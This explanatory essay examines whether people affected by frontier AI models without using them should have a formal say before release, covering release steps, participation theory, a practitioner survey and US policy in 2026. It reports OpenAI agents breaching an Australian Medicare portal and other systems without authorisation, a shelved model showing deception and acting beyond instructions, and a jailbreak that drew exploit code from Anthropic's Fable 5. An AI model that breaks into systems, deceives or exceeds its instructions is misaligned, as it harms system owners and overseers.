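# Giving people affected by frontier AI, but not using it, a formal say before models are released

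## Who is affected by a frontier model without using it, and what is decided before release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Most are large language models, which write text and computer code and now often work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps by browsing websites and running programs on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in building them, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive US think tank. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build them. A model at the frontier this year will probably be ordinary in two years, so a rule about frontier models covers a changing set of products.

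Deployment means making a model available outside the team that built it, whether to selected partners, to paying customers or as files that anyone can download. The developer decides whether to deploy, and in 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision. Customers have some influence because they can switch to another provider. But a model also affects people and organizations that never use it, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger alters with it or an agency whose server an AI agent breaks into. An affected non-user is anyone whose interests a release may harm or help although they are not the model's customer or user. A formal voice would give affected non-users a right, set by rule, to learn of a pending decision, put a view on record and have the decision-maker consider it. Whether that right would be of any use depends partly on what remains undecided when they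 speak.

### The steps of a release

Pre-deployment review is any examination of a model, by its developer, a hired evaluator or a government, that can change whether or how the model is released. The large American releases of 2026 went through roughly the same steps.

Developers begin testing a model inside the company before training has finished, using several snapshots saved along the way. At Anthropic these include a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives an idea of what the model could do for someone who got round them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests in seven areas: catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, agent safety, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), model welfare, and general capabilities. Some of these tests help determine whether the model has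 crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged, for instance, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It kept the previous version's biological safeguards.

The model's effect on employment is not among the seven areas. Anthropic measured how well the model performs legal and office work, but reported the results under capabilities.

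A developer's internal review can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

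Outside evaluators test the model next, often while internal tests are still running, and advise the company, which makes the release decision. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house but gave external testers versions of the model with and without training against harmful behaviour, and it considers their input when deciding whether to launch. One tester was METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic product head listed internal evaluations, internal red-teaming (attempts by staff to provoke bad behaviour) and external adversarial testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

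Government access is the newest step, and an executive order of June 2026 describes it as voluntary. OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June 2026, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for about 20 partners, whom officials had approved individually. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had clearance for a wide release by 8 July. A limited preview can therefore be a decision point, because the developer or the government can still widen access, keep it as it is or end it, even though the model is already in use.

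Much of the decision to make a model generally available, so that anyone can sign up, concerns the terms of release. Anthropic releases one model in two forms: Fable for the public, with filters on biology and hacking, and Mythos, with looser filters, for organisations it has vetted. With Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A wide margin means more refused requests for users, while much of the benefit goes to other people, such as the owners of software that an attacker might otherwise break into. Non-users therefore have as clear an interest as customers in how wide the margin is set.

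The decision also stays open after release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Anthropic found in its own tests that much weaker models could do what the report described, but it still trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

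Anthropic could do this because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall copies of the weights, even if it stops hosting the files, so a decision to release them can only be changed before publication.

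### Who the non-users are

Researchers who study participation in design use terms for these people that don't quite match. In value-sensitive design, a method for building ethical concerns into technology, an indirect stakeholder is anyone a system can affect without their interacting with it. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, use a narrower category for people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one, such as those whose online posts become training data. This category would exclude a girl in a doctored photograph, who may not have influenced any AI system. The wider definition may include too many people. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when AI systems face the public. For a widely used model, nearly everyone is, and a right that everyone holds equally is hard to organise.

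Asking who stands to lose something specific helps identify the people affected. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, in a passage that the Center for American Progress quotes, divides the risks of frontier systems into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread adoption. Each type of risk affects a different group of non-users.

#### Targets of misuse

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok to remove the clothing from images of women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

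The best available count of the sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose findings Gilmour (2026) reported in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January and scaled up the result, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children. The total corresponds to about 13,000 images in the sample, so its sampling error is small. The figure for children corresponds to only about 100, so sampling error alone could put it off by roughly a fifth in either direction.

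The larger unknown is how many people Grok's users wronged, since the figure of 3 million counts images. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, and did not determine consent. Some of the images may show invented people, or users who altered pictures of themselves. Other people may appear in dozens of images each.

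Nobody could have named those individuals before the feature came out, but the group was easy to describe (women and children with photographs online), and organisations that campaign against online abuse could have spoken for it. Few steps separate the model from the harm, since a user makes a request and Grok both creates and publishes the image. The harm is harder to undo. X restricted the feature in steps between 8 and 14 January, but on 15 January 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on the site, as South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* noted. That is about 30 images, so the percentage is rough. Deleting a post also does not remove copies that people have already saved.

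The harm followed the launch of an image feature and required none of the weapons or hacking abilities for which developers set their catastrophic-risk thresholds. A review that opens only when a new and more capable model is ready could miss a similar case.

#### People whose systems or data an agent breaches

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

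Reports disagree about what the portal held. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) mentions "private information" but adds that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence at that point of access to personal information, and Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the contents as non-sensitive statistics. OpenAI's own review also found no sign that the agent had read patient-level records. The milder description seems right, which makes this a serious intrusion with limited known damage.

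The harm, however, came from an unreleased internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the episode "during internal training and evaluation". OpenAI's agents also got into systems of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department, and in July they breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, and its later system card refers to disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

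A right to speak before deployment would have come too late for Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The decision that mattered was to give an agent without the usual safeguards access to the live internet. OpenAI has since changed this, and agents in those research environments now get web pages from a stored copy. For non-users to have a say about this kind of harm, they need a say over testing as well as release, or someone has to set rules for testing in advance. Release review still matters, since the same behaviour could appear in a public model. In Fable 5.1's system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents.

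The victims of a breach are the hardest to identify beforehand. They could include almost any organisation with a server on the internet, along with the people whose data it keeps. OpenAI had to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" to find out whose systems its agents had broken into. The agent breached the portal directly, with no malicious user involved. An agency can fix the hole in its server, but it can't undo the exposure of files that have already been read. That seems to have mattered little in the Medicare case, but it would have mattered a great deal if the files had been patient records.

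#### Workers whose jobs are at risk

Workers are probably the largest group and the least well documented. The International AI Safety Report classes mass job displacement as a systemic risk, but that classification is not a measure of jobs lost. Ajmani and colleagues point to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over the threat of AI to their work. The strike is good evidence of what writers feared and of how a union lets people act on a fear, but it is little evidence of how many jobs have been lost.

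Tying losses to one release would be harder still. An employer who hires fewer junior staff may be reacting to a new model, an older model from another developer, interest rates, or a guess about what next year's models will do. Each release also adds only incrementally to what existing models can do. A single release's effect on employment could be anywhere from negligible to large, and any specific figure would be falsely precise.

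Still, workers are easier to identify in advance than the owners of breached systems. A developer that tests its model on legal work has a rough idea of which occupations to ask, and some of those occupations have unions or professional bodies. A release affects workers through a long causal chain that involves thousands of separate decisions by employers. Money can replace lost wages, at least for a time, but it is less clear what would compensate someone whose career never started because the entry-level jobs had disappeared.

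### From being told to having a veto

"A say" can mean very different things. The usual way to sort them is Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder, which ranks forms of citizen participation in public programmes by how much power they give citizens. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing and consulting people are in the middle, and Arnstein classed both as tokenism because officials can listen and then do what they had already planned.

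For the release of a model, four rungs are enough.

| Rung | What the affected non-user may do | What the decision-maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn that a release is pending and what the tests found | Give notice while the decision is still open |
| Comment | Put a view or evidence on record | Consider it and, in stronger versions, answer it |
| Intervention | Join the proceeding as a party, with rights to evidence and argument | Decide on a record that includes the intervenor's case |
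| Veto | Refuse | Stop, or change the release until the objection falls away |

People with a formal voice have a right to receive information and to comment, and their comments must be considered. An intervenor, an outsider whom an agency admits as a party to its proceeding, has more rights than that, but neither can block a release.

Ajmani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder differently, using three rungs: informedness, consent and agency. Each rung depends on the one below it. They developed the ladder alongside interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, enough to reveal frustrations but too few to show how common they are. The order is useful because a person who doesn't know that a release is coming, or can't follow the test results, gains little from a right to comment. Consent is less suited to model releases. A person can sensibly refuse to hand over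 their own data, and the refusal affects only their own data. But a release is a single decision for everybody, so requiring everyone affected to consent would give each of them a veto. Comment and intervention exist largely to give people a say in such decisions that falls between silence and a veto.

Even giving notice, the most basic form of participation, takes some care. When OpenAI finally told Services Australia about the breach, on 10 September, it emailed an address meant for public tip-offs. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Giving notice beforehand to people who don't know they have anything at stake would be much harder than notifying a government agency with a cybersecurity team after a breach.

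### A say beforehand and a remedy afterwards

People harmed by a model may be able to sue or complain to a regulator if they meet the court's or agency's test for who can bring a case. Even those who qualify can act only after they have been harmed, which makes these remedies very different from a formal say before release.

For breaches, remedies afterwards work better than comments before release, because almost nobody can tell in advance who will suffer one. People who complain afterwards know they are victims and can point to what happened, whereas people commenting before release have only a prediction and may not know that it concerns them. A court can also award compensation, which no comment procedure does. But a remedy depends on the victim finding out. Services Australia went 83 days without word from OpenAI, and might never have known about the breach without OpenAI's own review.

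A lawsuit usually also requires proof that the defendant caused the loss. A person depicted in a Grok image may be able to prove this, but a translator with fewer clients than last year almost certainly can't show that a particular developer is responsible. A risk only has to be plausible to be worth hearing about before a release decision, so workers, who have the weakest prospects in court, may have the most to gain from being heard before release.

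The two can influence each other. Amazon's report on Fable 5 was in effect a complaint about a model already on sale, and within three weeks it had changed the terms on which the public could use the model. But Amazon is a partner of Anthropic's with skilled researchers and the attention of the US government, and few affected non-users could expect as quick a hearing. Complaints can also change how a model is used only while the developer controls it. Once the weights are public, a complaint can still lead to compensation or influence the next release, but the developer can't recall the model.

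## Why might being affected give someone a right to be heard?

Companies often make decisions that hurt outsiders without asking them first. A supermarket that opens beside a corner shop may ruin the owner, and few people think the owner should have had a say. Anyone who wants a formal voice for non-users therefore has to explain why releasing a frontier model is different. Democratic theory offers the most general reason. Three narrower ones concern what non-users know, their inability to leave, and the risks a developer imposes on them.

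### The all-affected principle

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. As Fung and Gray recount in *The All-Affected Principle*, Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also worried that it was absurd, because a Latin American friend had suggested, half-seriously, that his people should vote in US elections. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to AI systems because they already influence who gets a loan or a university place.

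The difficulty is working out whom a decision affects. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin included everyone whom any of the options might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains his reasoning with a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only the people actually affected may take part, nobody can say who they are until the decision has been made. But a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could always go to another, so almost any decision might affect almost anybody. Goodin accepted this and concluded that the ideal would be to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything", wherever the decision is made, though he granted that this may be wildly impractical.

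Likewise, releasing a model may harm one group, and holding it back may disadvantage another. If a billion people use the model, the principle covers nearly everyone, so it doesn't help an official decide whom to notify. Lagerspetz makes the general point that the principle attracted people because it seemed to identify who should decide, which it fails to do on Goodin's reading.

Including too many people can also do damage. Lagerspetz disagrees with Goodin, who thought it harmless because voters with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand people with a real stake and a million without one. The million may vote out of prejudice or for trivial reasons, and they would then decide the outcome for the thousand. The people who would enjoy an image-editing feature could easily outnumber those it humiliates.

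The political scientist Archon Fung's *The Principle of Affected Interests* (2013) extends the principle to private companies but narrows the test: people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. Who qualifies can change over time. Residents of one town, for example, have no right to influence a neighbouring town's decisions until it builds power plants whose toxins drift over the boundary. This flexibility suits model releases quite well, because developers release models often and can learn from each release who was harmed. After Grok's undressing images of January 2026, reviewers of an image feature should know to consider women and children with photographs online, but including people only after a harm does not help the first victims.

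Being deeply affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to a say in it. Stilz (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, gives the example of the 35,315 applicants whom Harvard rejected in 2016. They outnumbered Harvard's students and faculty, so if they could have voted on admissions, Harvard would probably have had to admit them. Stilz would protect outsiders by limiting what Harvard may decide (it may not reject people for their race or sex), but would still let Harvard choose its students.

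A developer could say the same about its models, but comparable limits are largely missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the criteria for acceptable risk among the unsolved problems, and includes affected members of the public among those who should work on them. It leaves the related problem of how to trade off competing objectives in a deployment decision to developers' staff and academic specialists. That division is defensible if the criteria are set first, but until they are, each release decision partly decides by default what risk is acceptable.

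Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, separates who should make a decision from how they should make it. She thinks other people's interests usually bear on how a decision should be made. This makes Dahl's principle much less absurd, because a decision-maker can take account of many people without giving each a vote. It also leaves open whether those people need to speak at all, or whether a conscientious official could consider their interests without hearing from them.

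### What non-users know

People affected by a model should be heard partly because the official may not know what their interests are or how the model could damage them. For example, an evaluator can easily test whether a model refuses to help find a named stranger. But someone who works with stalking victims would point out that the stalker is often a former partner, who knows the answers to the victim's security questions and will ask for help recovering "my" account. Similarly, a test that scores one request at a time would miss the harm in a scam where each message may look harmless, because the damage comes from the order of the messages and from keeping the victim away from anyone who might object.

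The best evidence that such knowledge matters comes from outside AI. Fung draws on the legal scholar Susan Sturm's work on subtle workplace discrimination, in which colleagues exclude women from informal networks or undermine their reputation for competence. Anti-discrimination law had worked fairly well against open discrimination but much less well against these habits, which vary between workplaces. Many firms made progress when groups of employees and managers together investigated the patterns in their own workplace, often after prodding from outside advocates.

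That example supports a comment procedure less than it first appears to. Sturm found that the victims often couldn't see the pattern either, and that joint investigation revealed it. An open call for comments would probably have produced many separate grievances. People who are not victims themselves, such as bank fraud teams and refuge workers, also have much of the relevant knowledge about AI misuse, and a developer could hire them. A detailed public comment on how a fraud works would also show others how to commit it, so the most useful evidence may have to be confidential.

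The argument that affected people know things developers don't is weakest where the harm is new. The staff of Services Australia knew their Medicare portal far better than OpenAI did, but they had no reason to expect that an AI agent would break into it.

### Customers can leave

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation's performance declines, people can leave (exit) or complain (voice). A company has a reason to listen to customers who complain, because they may leave next. It doesn't have this reason to listen to non-users, who have nothing to cancel. To protect themselves, a woman can take her photographs offline and an agency can disconnect its server, but each then gives something up because of a product that somebody else uses.

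A campaign by ChatGPT users gives some idea of the difference. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It still retired the model on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X from the campaign to keep GPT-4o.

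So the users won about six months. It is unclear how much their threat to leave helped, since Wu studied what people posted and didn't count cancellations. OpenAI had money at stake. By one outside estimate, ChatGPT's mobile revenue had risen 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024. But bad publicity may have mattered as much, and non-users can generate that too. Threatening to leave is also less effective when customers have built habits around one product that they can't transfer to another.

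OpenAI had presented GPT-5's lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement over GPT-4o, but the users campaigned for the older model. Whoever was right, customers can push a company towards what they want by threatening to cancel their subscriptions. A user's family might have wanted something else, but they did not have that leverage.

### Justifying a risk to the person who bears it

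In a recent interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This objection would hold even if he were right about the benefits and the total gain exceeded the total loss, because the people who lose may not be the ones who gain. They can ask why the loss should fall on them.

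The philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon give this complaint a theoretical basis. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws on them to propose that developers should be able to justify an AI system's goals and standards to each stakeholder, on grounds that none can reasonably reject. By this standard, a small convenience for each of a million users wouldn't automatically justify a release to the girl in a doctored photograph. But an objection has to be reasonable. Drivers impose a risk of death on pedestrians without asking them, and a pedestrian who demanded an end to all driving would be unreasonable, because they would be ignoring what everybody else would lose.

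A justification also doesn't have to involve a conversation. Lagerspetz explains that, for the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion, whether or not the discussion happens. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, similarly doubts that having interests at stake is enough to earn access to the decision. In his view, people can generally demand due consideration, sometimes a chance to put their case directly, and only rarely a place in the body that decides.

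Miller's position works well when the decision-maker is reasonably impartial. A developer judging its own release has revenue and competitors to think about, and it will tend to imagine the objections it can answer. That seems to be the best reason for hearing from affected people directly instead of imagining what they would say.

### Elected governments and absent beneficiaries

Non-users who are citizens of a democracy already have representatives. The UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament, informed by research, innovation and academic institutions. The political theorist Sarah Song defends a related view in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, arguing that the state should set the limits of the group that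 governs itself. Unlike the people who turn up to a consultation, an elected government can weigh the interests of fraud victims against those of patients and answer for the result at an election.

This is a serious objection to letting non-users decide, but a weaker one to hearing them, since a minister who listens to victims still makes the decision. The committee's own findings also weaken the claim that representation already works. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, its testing body relies on companies' cooperation, and most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms beyond its jurisdiction. British voters also cannot remove the American government, which negotiates with OpenAI.

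Austin uses opinion polls to argue that Americans are badly represented too. In one poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and in another, 86% said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The administration, meanwhile, has pressed companies to go faster. The polls show a gap between opinion and policy, but this argument is weaker than the one from jurisdiction, because the polls don't separate users from non-users and governments go against majority opinion on many subjects.

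People who would gain from a release are a problem for both sides. If a hospital could use a new model to find security flaws in its software, its patients would benefit without using the model themselves, and they would lose something if the release were delayed. Lagerspetz holds that only harms can create rights to participate, which would exclude these patients. But it is hard to separate suffering a harm from missing a benefit when a hacker steals a patient's records during the delay. A fair procedure would have to admit these people as well. They are probably even harder to find than victims, but they have an advantage because the developer already wants to argue for release.

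### Coercion or serious harm

Some theorists replace "affected" with "subjected" to avoid giving everyone a right to be heard. On this view, a person should have a say when a government binds them by law or forces them to obey. Miller prefers this principle for deciding who should belong to a democratic electorate, because coercion brings a risk of domination and a vote offers some protection against it. Andrić (2020) argues in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* that the principle picks out the wrong people on both the legal and the coercive reading. Valentini asks why coercion should be special, when a decision that drastically reduces someone's options can also damage their autonomy.

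Under the coercion test, the developer would have the best claim to be heard about a model release, which is an odd result. A developer doesn't coerce non-users by releasing a model, and neither does a government by allowing the release. But the government did coerce Anthropic when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Serious and concentrated harm is a better test. It clearly covers the women and children in Grok's images. It also covers a translator who loses most of her work, if she can show that models like the one under review plausibly caused the loss. Owners of vulnerable servers may suffer severe harm, but before a release they can qualify only as a group.

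The test excludes the risk that a model helps someone start a pandemic, because that risk falls on everyone. Elected governments have their best claim to speak for people on risks like this, which makes the exclusion a less serious defect than it seems. Voters within a country share the danger, so their legislature has little reason to overlook it on behalf of a majority. A formal say would add most for small groups, who can be outvoted every time, and for foreigners, who can't vote in that country.

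### How much of a say each argument supports

The all-affected principle supports giving the general public information and an opportunity to comment, but not a veto, because almost no model would be released if everyone had one. Lagerspetz similarly concludes that people whose lives a decision significantly affects may be entitled to information, consultation or an appeal, but not to an equal vote. If influence should also grow with the stakes, as Fung suggests, those facing the most serious harm could claim the stronger role of intervenor.

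Local knowledge justifies letting people who have it comment, and giving them enough information about the model beforehand to make their evidence relevant. It doesn't justify a veto, because knowing how fraudsters work doesn't qualify someone to weigh fraud against medical research. The argument from exit supports a right to comment and get a reply, because people who don't use the product can't get attention as customers do, by threatening to leave. It doesn't support more than that, because a customer who cancels doesn't stop anyone else from using the product.

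The duty to justify risk demands the most of the developer or government, which must disclose the risk and give reasons that address the people who will bear it, not just promise to read their comments. If the harm would be severe, concentrated and hard to reverse, there may be no adequate reason, and then the model should not be released in that form. Even so, a general rule would usually be safer than giving a veto to whoever objects. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes the safety thresholds for release among the decisions that might suit a democratic process. An advantage of thresholds is that people can debate them before any particular model is awaiting release.

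## What say do affected non-users have today?

Developers may ask affected non-users for their views, and plenty of guidance recommends it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares this guidance with what people who build AI systems report doing. The researchers read 56 documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO and Amnesty International, surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them.

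In the guidance, 26 of the 29 organisations recommend involving outsiders to give affected people more power over decisions, and 22 recommend it to anticipate risks. The practitioners mostly had commercial reasons. The most common was to understand stakeholders' needs, which 58% chose, and in practice this usually meant the needs of users and customers. Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people their system affected.

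Each respondent answered for one system they had worked on. About 32% said it affected non-users, but only 11% had involved any. The 11% includes people who didn't think their system affected non-users, so the gap is wider than it looks. The percentages in the study's appendix imply that only 6 of the roughly 42 respondents who thought their system affected non-users had involved any, compared with about 8 of the other 88. The difference between these rates (14% and 9%) isn't statistically significant, though with so few cases the survey could have detected only a large one.

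Teams also tended to consult people late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after a team has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or affected non-users to set a system's objective. One had found significant risks to a vulnerable group and said that management cared only about bad press.

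These figures are a rough guide at best. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through their own online networks. Men made up 82% of the sample, 84% of respondents lived in Europe, and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already cared about it, and practice elsewhere may be worse. Nothing indicates that any respondent worked on a frontier model. About two-thirds of the systems were for internal use by the respondent's employer or a customer organisation, and the people affected by such a tool are much easier to list than those affected by a general-purpose model. A frontier developer has more money to spend on consultation but the same commercial incentive to listen mainly to customers.

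Legal pressure may lead more developers to involve affected non-users. In regulated industries, 17% of respondents had involved them, compared with 5% in unregulated ones. This difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only weak evidence. But respondents who involved outsiders to meet a legal requirement ranked that reason second in importance among the reasons listed. Kallina and colleagues recommend using the law to widen the range of people developers consult.

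### What the American executive order provides

The central text in the United States is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 requires several agencies to develop a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

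Cyber capability is the only criterion for review. A model that could produce convincing fake nudes or do most of a paralegal's work wouldn't be covered unless it was also good at hacking. So the review considers people whose systems or data an attacker might reach, but leaves out most other targets of misuse and workers whose jobs are at risk.

The same section asks the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that many news reports got the timing wrong. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the order sets no date by which the public must get it, so in principle the partners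 could keep it to themselves indefinitely. There are also no criteria for choosing the partners.

Early access is partly meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so infrastructure operators are obvious candidates for trusted partners. Section 2 separately directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It also has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse where the AI industry and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

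Early access is the only thing the order offers outsiders before a release. It lets a hospital find the holes in its own software before attackers get a similar tool, which may well be worth more to it than a right to comment. But the hospital can't insist on being a partner, and nobody has to consider its view if it thinks the release should wait. Once it runs the model, it is also a user and has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. A utility that isn't selected gets no notice, and neither does the general public.

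Section 5 states that the order creates no right that any party can enforce in court against the United States. Executive orders routinely include this sentence, and it applies equally to developers. However, developers have a role in designing the framework, and Just Security notes that the order names no other group outside government that will help write the rules.

### How the voluntary scheme became approval in practice

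The order also bars reading section 3 as authorising mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different power to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Even Anthropic, the developer, had little chance to be heard when the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and applied to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". It didn't propose a role in that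 process for people outside the company and the government.

Next, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke to Sam Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' source. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) reported that Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

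When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a "green light" for the full release, a White House official disputed the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The Center for American Progress argues instead that the scheme is voluntary "in name only" because the action against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer.

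The White House is right about what the order requires. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, so treating the government's request as optional would have been reckless. The threat probably doesn't fully explain why OpenAI complied, since Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, which it wanted to release, until officials were satisfied, so at least that release required government approval in practice.

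As long as White House officials deny that they decide anything, they have no pending decision to announce to affected non-users and no reasons to publish afterwards. The known participants in the talks were company executives and technical staff, government testers, White House officials and two cabinet secretaries. The officials did have non-users in mind, because worrying about hacking largely means worrying about the people who get hacked. But nobody outside the talks could correct the officials if they misjudged which hospitals were vulnerable or how much a delay would hurt the people defending them.

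The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had still not published it by mid-October. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A hearing before release would matter most for these models because a developer can't recall them, but the framework provides no review of them in which to hold one.

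### Bills before Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute, but the leading proposals focus on the relationship between developers and the government. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require the largest developers to publish model cards (short documents describing a model and its tests), manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. As Ripon Advance describes it, the lawmakers' summary includes no comment period, public hearing or right to petition for a review. This suggests that these measures are not among the sponsors' priorities, but the bill itself may still contain them, since a summary can leave out procedural details.

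Model cards and incident reports would give non-users information, which is the lowest level of participation, but perhaps only after the developer had decided to release the model.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays its terms from a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

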